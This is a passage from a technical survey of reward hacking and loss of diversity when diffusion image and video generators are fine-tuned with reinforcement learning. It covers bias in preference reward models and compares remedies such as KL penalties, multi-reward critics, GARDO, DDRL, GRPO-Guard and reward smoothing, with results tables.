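Equal rewards don't prevent collapse either. With a pass-or-fail reward, any mixture of passing images is optimal, but training still tends to favour the ones the model already makes most often. Take a made-up model that chooses among three images by assigning each a number, called a logit, and converting the logits to probabilities. The policy gradient changes the logit of image $i$ in proportion to

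$$p_i\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

where $p_i$ is the image's probability and $\bar R$ is the average reward. Suppose images A and B pass and image C fails, and the model starts by making them 30%, 10% and 60% of the time. A's logit rises three times as fast as B's, although both earn the same reward. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, A makes up 96% of the passing images, up from 75%. A real generator shares its weights among all images, so the numbers are only an illustration.

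GRPO can add to the problem because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two nearly identical images with rewards of 0.799 and 0.801 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if their rewards were 0 and 1. The model then keeps training on differences that may only be errors in the reward model.

Image models lose variety when trained on a reward, though how much depends on the method. In Yan and colleagues' runs, LPIPS, which here measures how different a model's images look from one another, fell by 7% with DDPO and by 20% with TDPO, but hardly changed with DPOK. Zhang and Liu tested Flow-GRPO and found that a similar measure fell by a third. Using a critic as a baseline doesn't remove the cause of this loss, because it leaves the objective unchanged.

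### Is the reward at fault, or the way training uses it?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward hacking happens because rewards leave out information. People care about many features of an output, but a reward compresses them into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Strong optimization finds the ones that are easiest to produce, even if people would reject them. In Hong and colleagues' image pairs, for example, the object detector usually gave the clean object and the broken one the same score.

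Yan and colleagues argue that giving every denoising step the same final reward encourages shortcuts. They say this reward has little to do with what the model does in the early steps, when the latent is mostly noise. In the last steps the picture is nearly fixed, so further training on the reward only exaggerates details. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in *PAST*, attributing structural distortions partly to the lack of feedback during denoising. Both papers come from the same group, so neither independently supports the other.

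SGPO, the method in *Explore or Converge?*, divides denoising into stages and gives each its own reward:

- In the early steps, the model earns more for moving the latent further from the starting noise.
- In the middle steps, it earns the ordinary final reward plus a bonus for changing its guess at the finished image, as long as the change improves agreement with the prompt.
- In the late steps, it loses reward if its guess moves away from the image that the original model would have made.

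SGPO kept more variety than the older methods at almost the same aesthetic score, but this doesn't show that the repeated reward caused the difference. SGPO also adds a bonus for exploration in the middle stage and a term that keeps the model close to the original in the late stage. Either could reduce reward hacking even if steps shared the final reward as before. Results from a variant with one fixed exploration reward at every stage also suggest this. In runs trained on PickScore, the aesthetic score was 5.31 for the baseline, 5.67 for this variant and 5.81 for full SGPO. Nearly three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't require separate stages, though the variant achieved only a third of the improvement in inception score.

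There is also a theoretical objection, which is that repeating the reward at every step doesn't create a new way to exploit it. Giving the reward $R$ at each of $T$ steps makes the total $T\cdot R$, which is maximized by the same images as $R$. As shown earlier, using one advantage for a whole trajectory also gives the same average gradient as a perfect critic's step-by-step credit, under suitable assumptions. Repeating the reward does make the gradient noisier, though, and noisy updates could damage the pictures by moving the weights in directions that don't affect the reward. If so, larger batches should reduce the damage at the same reward.

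Yan and colleagues' account is also weak on the early steps. LPO got nearly its full GenEval gain from training only on very noisy latents, so preferences can evidently guide early steps when the feedback is specific to them. Janus-Pro has no denoising stages, so a mismatch between stages can't explain its failures, although training an autoregressive model may also repeat one reward across many tokens.

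How much a better critic could fix depends on which account is right. If the reward omits something important, a critic trained to predict that reward will omit it too, and a more accurate critic may only help the model exploit the omission sooner. In that case, adding ArtifactReward to the critic's target would help more than improving its predictions. If the problem is noisy credit, a good critic should help, mainly in the late steps. Liang and colleagues scored each model only on its own training reward, so their results can't show which account is right. A more informative experiment would train one model with GRPO and another with a critic until both reached the same reward, then compare how varied their outputs are, how often they contain broken objects, and how they score on other measures.

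Spreading the reward over the steps has had mixed results so far. In Yan and colleagues' table, DenseReward did better than DDPO on HPS and the inception score but worse on ImageReward and LPIPS.

### Social bias in preference rewards

A reward can also be wrong because the people who supplied the training data were biased. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank images of faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. They did this even when asked to judge image quality, though less strongly than when asked for their aesthetic preference.

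Reward models trained on such judgments show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). Its correlation with ImageReward was 0.30, perhaps because the instructions to ImageReward's annotators put less weight on personal taste. The edits might also have changed image quality, but attractiveness still correlated with HPSv3 on unedited photographs (0.35).

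Training passes this bias on to the generator. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore, using methods that follow the reward's gradient. In both cases the faces became younger, more female and, according to a separate network, more attractive. Both runs used preference rewards, with no run on another kind of reward for comparison. The result may also not carry over fully to PPO and GRPO, which don't use the reward's gradient. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that methods with direct access to this gradient are more prone to reward hacking.

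In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared two video models tuned on preference rewards with the models they were tuned from. The prompts described a person doing something, such as baking or fishing, without giving a gender.

| Model | Men, when the prompt gives an ethnicity | White people, when it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope | 74% | 91% |
| InstructVideo (tuned from ModelScope) | 76% | 93% |
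| VideoCrafter-2 | 88% | 83% |
| T2V-Turbo (tuned from VideoCrafter-2) | 92% | 78% |

The share of men rose in both pairs, while the share of White people rose in one and fell in the other. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the preference reward, because T2V-Turbo's training also used two other reward models. Cai and colleagues provide better evidence that the reward itself causes the shift. They also tuned a single video model with different reward models, and report that the gender balance shifted towards whichever gender the reward favoured.

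Other tests raise a reward by adjusting only the starting noise, without changing the generator's weights. Mannering and colleagues did this with HPSv2.1 as the reward and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On the image generator PixArt-α, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the images matched the prompt less well, with their average attractiveness rating rising from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

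*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) used the same technique with prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", starting from noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. When the starting image showed a non-White person, a classifier labelled the person as White in 89% of cases after optimization for HPS, 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Some of this drift could come from the generator returning to its usual output, since the chosen starting noise may have been unusual. The large differences between rewards suggest that the reward matters as well.

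Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured sexual content, and found that raising PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This is a reason to be cautious about using PickScore as a training reward, but it doesn't reliably show what training would do. They optimized the noise for each image separately, whereas training changes the model's weights across many prompts, often with limits on how much the model can change.

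## Methods against reward hacking

Most attempts to prevent reward hacking begin with the KL penalty, which DPOK and Flow-GRPO use to keep a model close to its pretrained version. Newer methods add rewards that measure different qualities, apply the penalty only to suspicious images, or change how training uses the reward.

### What a KL penalty changes

With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximizes

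$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

The best possible model for this objective is the reweighted distribution that steering methods also aim for, $p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use it to compare two images $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{pre}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(b)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

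If two images earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model. The penalty therefore counteracts the drift towards one of several equally rewarded images.

The penalty helps less when the reward is wrong. Suppose the original model draws a complete street scene nine times as often as a bare version with the same objects on an empty background. The complete scene gets a reward of 0.7 and the bare one gets 1.0. With $\beta=0.1$, the bare version's share of these two kinds of image rises from 10% to 69%, while with $\beta=1$ it rises only to 13%. But the stronger penalty would hold back a real improvement just as much, because the formula includes the reward but not the picture's quality.

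*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) trains towards this optimum directly. Taking logarithms gives $R(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$, where $Z$ is unknown but the same for every image made from one prompt. Subtracting each side's average over those images removes $Z$, and training then makes the two sides match. The target distribution is unchanged, so a wrong reward distorts it in the same way.

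A KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to the original model, also helps when the reward is a trained network. *HPSv3++* (2026) points out that a frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the generator's images move away from those the reward model was trained on. The penalty slows that movement.

### Does the penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Flow-GRPO's results strongly support using the penalty. It left the final GenEval score unchanged and prevented nearly all of the loss in image quality measured by DeQA.

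Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the penalty slows the rise in reward, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. They give no scores, sample images or penalty weight for this result.

Both findings could be correct. DeQA measures distortion and damaged texture, while the hacking that Liang and colleagues describe is mainly missing backgrounds and repeated layouts. These can occur in a picture with clean textures. In theory, the optimum under the penalty is the distribution closest to the original among all those with the same average reward. If leaving out the background is the smallest change that achieves that reward, images from the closest distribution will lack backgrounds.

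In a partial test, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT and let one penalized run continue until its reward had nearly caught up. They measured diversity as the average distance between images for the same prompt in a vision network's feature space.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
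| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 0.62 | 11.78 |
| Penalty, 400 steps | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 1.14 | 13.87 |
| Penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 0.89 | 13.70 |

As the penalized run's GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, its other scores fell. PickScore dropped almost to the level of the unpenalized run, but HPSv3 stayed far higher than in that run. The penalty seems to have prevented some losses and postponed others, though the comparison isn't exact because the two runs still differ slightly in reward.

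In an older example, *PRDP* (2024) trained for 250 epochs on the LAION aesthetic score, which takes only the image as input. DDPO without a KL penalty ended up making similar images for all prompts, while PRDP, which has the penalty built in, still followed the prompts. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, though, and the evidence consists of sample images. *VARD* (2025), which combines a value function with a KL penalty, also reports less reward hacking.

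A penalty can also discourage useful changes. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models with Conditional Contrast* (2026) argues that limiting drift isn't enough, because part of what a model learns from rewards resembles the effect of classifier-free guidance and is worth keeping. Guidance at a scale of 5 raises the GenEval score of Z-Image, a pretrained image model, from 0.258 to 0.667 and its DeQA score from 3.02 to 3.92. A model trained without guidance, like those of Liang and colleagues, has to change a lot to match this, and an ordinary KL penalty would discourage that change. The paper's regularizer instead uses the pretrained model's guidance direction to shape the update.

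A KL penalty doesn't fix faults that the pretrained model already has. If the pretrained model draws warped rackets and the reward doesn't penalize them, keeping the fine-tuned model close to it preserves the fault.

### Several rewards, each with its own value head

Another remedy is to train on rewards with different weaknesses. A picture with the right objects on an empty background passes GenEval, but a human-preference model may give it a low score. Liang and colleagues therefore extended their critic to several rewards. One diffusion backbone computes the features of a noisy latent, and a separate value head predicts each reward from them, so the large backbone runs only once however many rewards there are.

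The heads are separate because the rewards have different scales and depend on different features of the image. GenEval scores are 0 or 1, while CLIP scores in these experiments average between about 0.22 and 0.34. A single head has to fit all these scales at once. The table compares separate heads and a single head with the other methods when training on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together, with equal weights.

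| Model | Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.2250 | 0.1727 | 0.1558 |
| | DDPO | 0.2590 | 0.2995 | 0.3830 |
| | GRPO | 0.2811 | 0.3474 | 0.4688 |
| | Critic, shared head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |
| | Critic, separate heads | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.2275 | 0.1750 | 0.2013 |
| | GRPO | 0.2803 | 0.3392 | 0.7705 |
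| | Critic, separate heads | 0.2772 | 0.3130 | 0.9241 |

On all three rewards, separate heads did better than a shared head, which did worse than GRPO. DDPO diverged on the larger model.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the critic scores much higher than GRPO on GenEval but lower on CLIP and HPSv2.1. This may be because the two methods scale their advantages differently. Liang and colleagues normalize all advantages together, so GenEval, whose rewards vary most from image to image, probably has the largest influence. GRPO normalizes within each prompt's group, which gives the rewards more equal influence. The critic's higher total score therefore doesn't show that it hacks rewards less. Liang and colleagues describe verifiable rewards such as GenEval as the most prone to shortcuts, and the critic did worse on HPSv2.1, which was supposed to counteract those shortcuts.

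The direct evidence that adding HPSv2.1 reduces reward hacking is a set of sample images, which are richer and more natural than those from training on GenEval alone. Liang and colleagues don't report the HPSv2.1 score of the GenEval-only model, which would have quantified the difference, and they used no human raters or held-out reward models. Xue and colleagues' experiment with FLUX is better evidence for combining rewards, because the GenEval score rose when they added CLIP to HPSv2.1, even though they didn't train on GenEval.

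It's also unclear how directly the rewards counteract each other. The training program draws prompts from three datasets in equal proportions and labels each prompt with a reward type. If HPSv2.1 doesn't score the pictures made from GenEval prompts, it can only affect them indirectly, through the model weights, which are trained on all the prompts.

Liang and colleagues write that training on multiple rewards delays hacking and makes it milder, but that shortcuts can take over if training continues long enough. They still recommend early stopping. Combining rewards also can't fix a fault that none of them detects. Hong and colleagues found that a model trained on both a preference score and an object detector still drew broken objects, so they added ArtifactReward.

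### Penalizing only suspicious images

He and colleagues designed GARDO to apply the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable, so that the penalty doesn't hold back real improvements. In other areas of reinforcement learning, a common way to find such cases is to train several value functions and measure how much they disagree. They judged that this would take too much computation for image generators, so GARDO instead compares the training reward with scores from two existing models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

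For each scorer, let $w$ be the share of images in the batch that an image beats. The uncertainty of image $x$ is

$$U(x)=w_{\text{train}}(x)-\tfrac12\big[w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big]$$

In GARDO, an image that beats 90% of the batch on text rendering but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.65. If it instead beats 80% on both aesthetics and ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.1. GARDO starts by penalizing the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. It raises that share by a tenth when a batch's average uncertainty is higher than in any of the last 20 epochs, and lowers it by a tenth when the average is lower than in any of them.

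With a pass-or-fail reward such as GenEval, a passing image beats only the images that fail. Once 95% of images pass, $w_{\text{train}}$ is therefore at most 0.05, and the images with the highest uncertainty are mostly those that the other two scorers rank lowest, whether or not they pass.

GARDO also updates the reference model that the penalty compares against. It replaces the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the KL divergence exceeds a small threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. This lets training keep making progress but removes any fixed limit on the total distance from the pretrained model, because the penalty measures only how far the model has moved since the latest reset. Over 2,000 steps, GARDO resets the reference at least 20 times.

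To encourage variety, GARDO measures each image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, in the feature space of a vision network called DINOv3. It multiplies the image's advantage by that distance only if the advantage is positive, so a bad image gains nothing by looking unusual. He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the advantage of diverse images, but unless the code rescales the distances, it would usually shrink that advantage in absolute terms. If the reported diversity of 21.84 is in hundredths, the average distance between the original model's images is 0.22, and the nearest neighbour is closer than that on average. Positive advantages would then shrink to about a fifth or less, while negative ones would keep their full size.

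The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO as the underlying method. In these runs, GRPO with a KL penalty also did not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward | Training | Training reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| | GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
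| | GRPO, penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.73 |
| | GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 19.98 |
| | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |
| OCR | None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| | GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| | GRPO, penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| | GARDO, longer training | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 | 21.03 |

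The GenEval runs took 2,000 steps and the OCR runs took 600, except for a longer one of 1,400. GARDO learned about as fast as GRPO without a penalty and lost much less on the other scores, though its HPSv3 score in the GenEval run still ended slightly below the original model's. In the OCR runs, longer training raised the reward from 0.92 to 0.96 and lowered all three other scores. Without a penalty, dropping the division by the standard deviation helped only a little, raising HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 in the GenEval runs.

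A uniform penalty can limit what a model learns, as a counting test by He and colleagues shows. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten.

| Training | Accuracy, one to nine objects | Accuracy, ten objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| GRPO, weak penalty | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 |

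He and colleagues also tried training on the two extra scorers, with a reward that was 80% OCR, 10% aesthetics and 10% ImageReward. The OCR score rose much more slowly than with GARDO. They don't report whether that model hacked its rewards less.

He and colleagues judged GARDO with automatic scores and sample images, without human raters. HPSv3, PickScore and CLIP are independent checks. The paper lists Aesthetics and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but they aren't independent because GARDO uses them to decide which images to penalize. GARDO is also limited by what those two scorers can detect. In Hong and colleagues' image pairs, both often gave the higher score to the broken object, so many such images would escape the penalty. GARDO doesn't always preserve variety either. With DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO, its diversity score was 14.57, a third below the original model's.

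DiverseGRPO (Liu, He and Li) is another method for preserving variety. It groups the images for a prompt into clusters with similar content and adds a bonus to each image's reward, with larger bonuses for images in smaller clusters. It also applies a stronger KL penalty during the early denoising steps, when the layout takes shape. The method raised a measure of variety by 13% to 18% at similar image quality.

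### Staying close to data instead of the old model

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, blame much of the remaining reward hacking on the usual KL penalty, which they consider unreliable. The penalty can fail, for example, because it compares the trained and pretrained models on latents that the trained model produces. Once these latents become unusual, the pretrained model's predictions for them may mean little.

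Their method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), reverses the direction of the divergence and replaces the pretrained model with a dataset:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model's weights, so lowering the divergence means making the data more likely under the model. The ordinary denoising loss does this approximately. DDRL therefore raises the reward while continuing to train on data, and it doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model.

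The direction of the divergence affects which failures it penalizes. Suppose the data contain two kinds of picture in equal numbers and the model makes only one of them. The usual divergence, with the model first, is then $\log2\approx0.69$, while DDRL's is infinite. If the model instead matches the data half the time and otherwise produces images that never occur in the data, DDRL's divergence is 0.69 and the usual one is infinite. DDRL should therefore preserve variety well but penalize strange new images that score well less than the usual divergence does.

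Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on video models, and NVIDIA used it for its video model Cosmos-Predict2.5. According to Liu, He and Li, the experiments took a million GPU-hours and included 10,000 human evaluations, by far the most for any remedy discussed here. Ye and colleagues also compared starting DDRL from the pretrained model with starting it after a round of supervised fine-tuning. The VideoAlign rewards were similar, and the denoising losses were 0.119 and 0.121, so the fine-tuning seems unnecessary. A low denoising loss shows that the model still fits its data, but doesn't rule out reward hacking in the clips it generates.

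In Su and colleagues' runs with a fixed video reward, continued training on real videos only slowed the decline. This is a reason for caution, although following the reward model's gradient may have made the problem harder. Training on real data also won't correct any bias or common defect in the dataset.

### Correcting PPO's clipping

GRPO-Guard addresses a technical cause of over-optimization. PPO's clipping works evenly only if the probability ratios are centred on 1, but in Flow-GRPO they tend to fall below 1.

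Suppose $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and the ratios in a batch average 0.9990, with a ratio of 0.9995 for a step from a good image and 0.9985 for a step from a bad one. The good step is below the upper limit of 1.0001, so PPO keeps making it more likely. The bad step is already below the lower limit of 0.9999, so it no longer contributes to the update. Training therefore keeps reinforcing high-scoring images without the intended limit, while low-scoring images have no effect.

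Liu, He and Li describe two corrections. GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average, which changes the two in the example to 1.0005 and 0.9995, and PPO then clips both. It also adjusts the weight of each gradient according to how far its ratio has moved from 1, so that extreme ratios don't dominate the update. (A batch's average can fall below the theoretical value of 1 because the batch seldom includes the rare, very large ratios.)

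The survey lists more stable clipping as the main result and gives no image-quality scores from people or held-out reward models. In Wang and colleagues' later comparison, this kind of normalization did slightly worse on OCR than their own method. Better clipping limits how fast the model can exploit a reward, but doesn't change which images earn a high reward. If a detector accepts an empty background, a model trained with GRPO-Guard would still learn to produce one, though probably more steadily.

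### Smoothing the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack. Its method applies to training that follows the reward's gradient, such as ReFL. A reward model can have narrow peaks, where a tiny change in the pixels raises the score a lot without improving the picture, and gradient-based training readily finds them.

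Sharpness measures how much the reward falls when the image changes slightly in the worst direction. During one training run of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. All three quantities change as training proceeds, so the correlations don't show that sharpness caused the decline in the other two scores.

Their remedy, RSA-FT, replaces the reward with its lowest value in a small neighbourhood:

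$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\Big)$$

If one image scores 0.9 but drops to 0.4 after a tiny change, and another scores 0.8 but drops only to 0.78, the second has the higher smoothed reward. RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights. It moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, generates the image with the changed weights, and uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. Neither step requires retraining the reward model, but generating the image again adds computation.

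The largest gain came from adding RSA-FT to AlignProp, a method that passes the reward's gradient back through a random number of denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding RSA-FT raised the training reward, HPSv2.1, from 24.93 to 32.02 (on a scale of 100), PickScore from 20.21 to 21.53 and ImageReward from 0.032 to 0.528. AlignProp alone had lowered PickScore below the untrained model's 20.55, but it had also barely raised HPSv2.1, from 23.57 to 24.93. Much of the gain from RSA-FT could therefore come from more effective training rather than less hacking.

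The gains were smaller with stronger methods. With ReFL on Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore rose from 22.37 to 22.41, compared with 22.40 for the untrained model. Some reported figures also disagree. For example, the ImageReward score for the same combination of methods is 1.452 in one table and 0.903 in another. The main evidence comes from held-out reward models. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but say this study was too small for firm conclusions.

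Like ReFL, RSA-FT can't use an object counter or a text recognizer directly. Kim and Sim suggest extending it to PPO but haven't tested this. RSA-FT might also help when steering with a critic, since the critic's gradient can have similar narrow errors.

Smoothing removes only narrow errors. If a reward model broadly favours saturated colours or attractive faces, small changes to the image won't lower the score much, and the smoothed reward will have the same bias. Correcting that requires changing the reward. D²-Align, another method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, looks for a direction in the reward model's feature space along which high-scoring images cluster, and removes it before computing the score. This helps only if the direction represents a style rather than quality.
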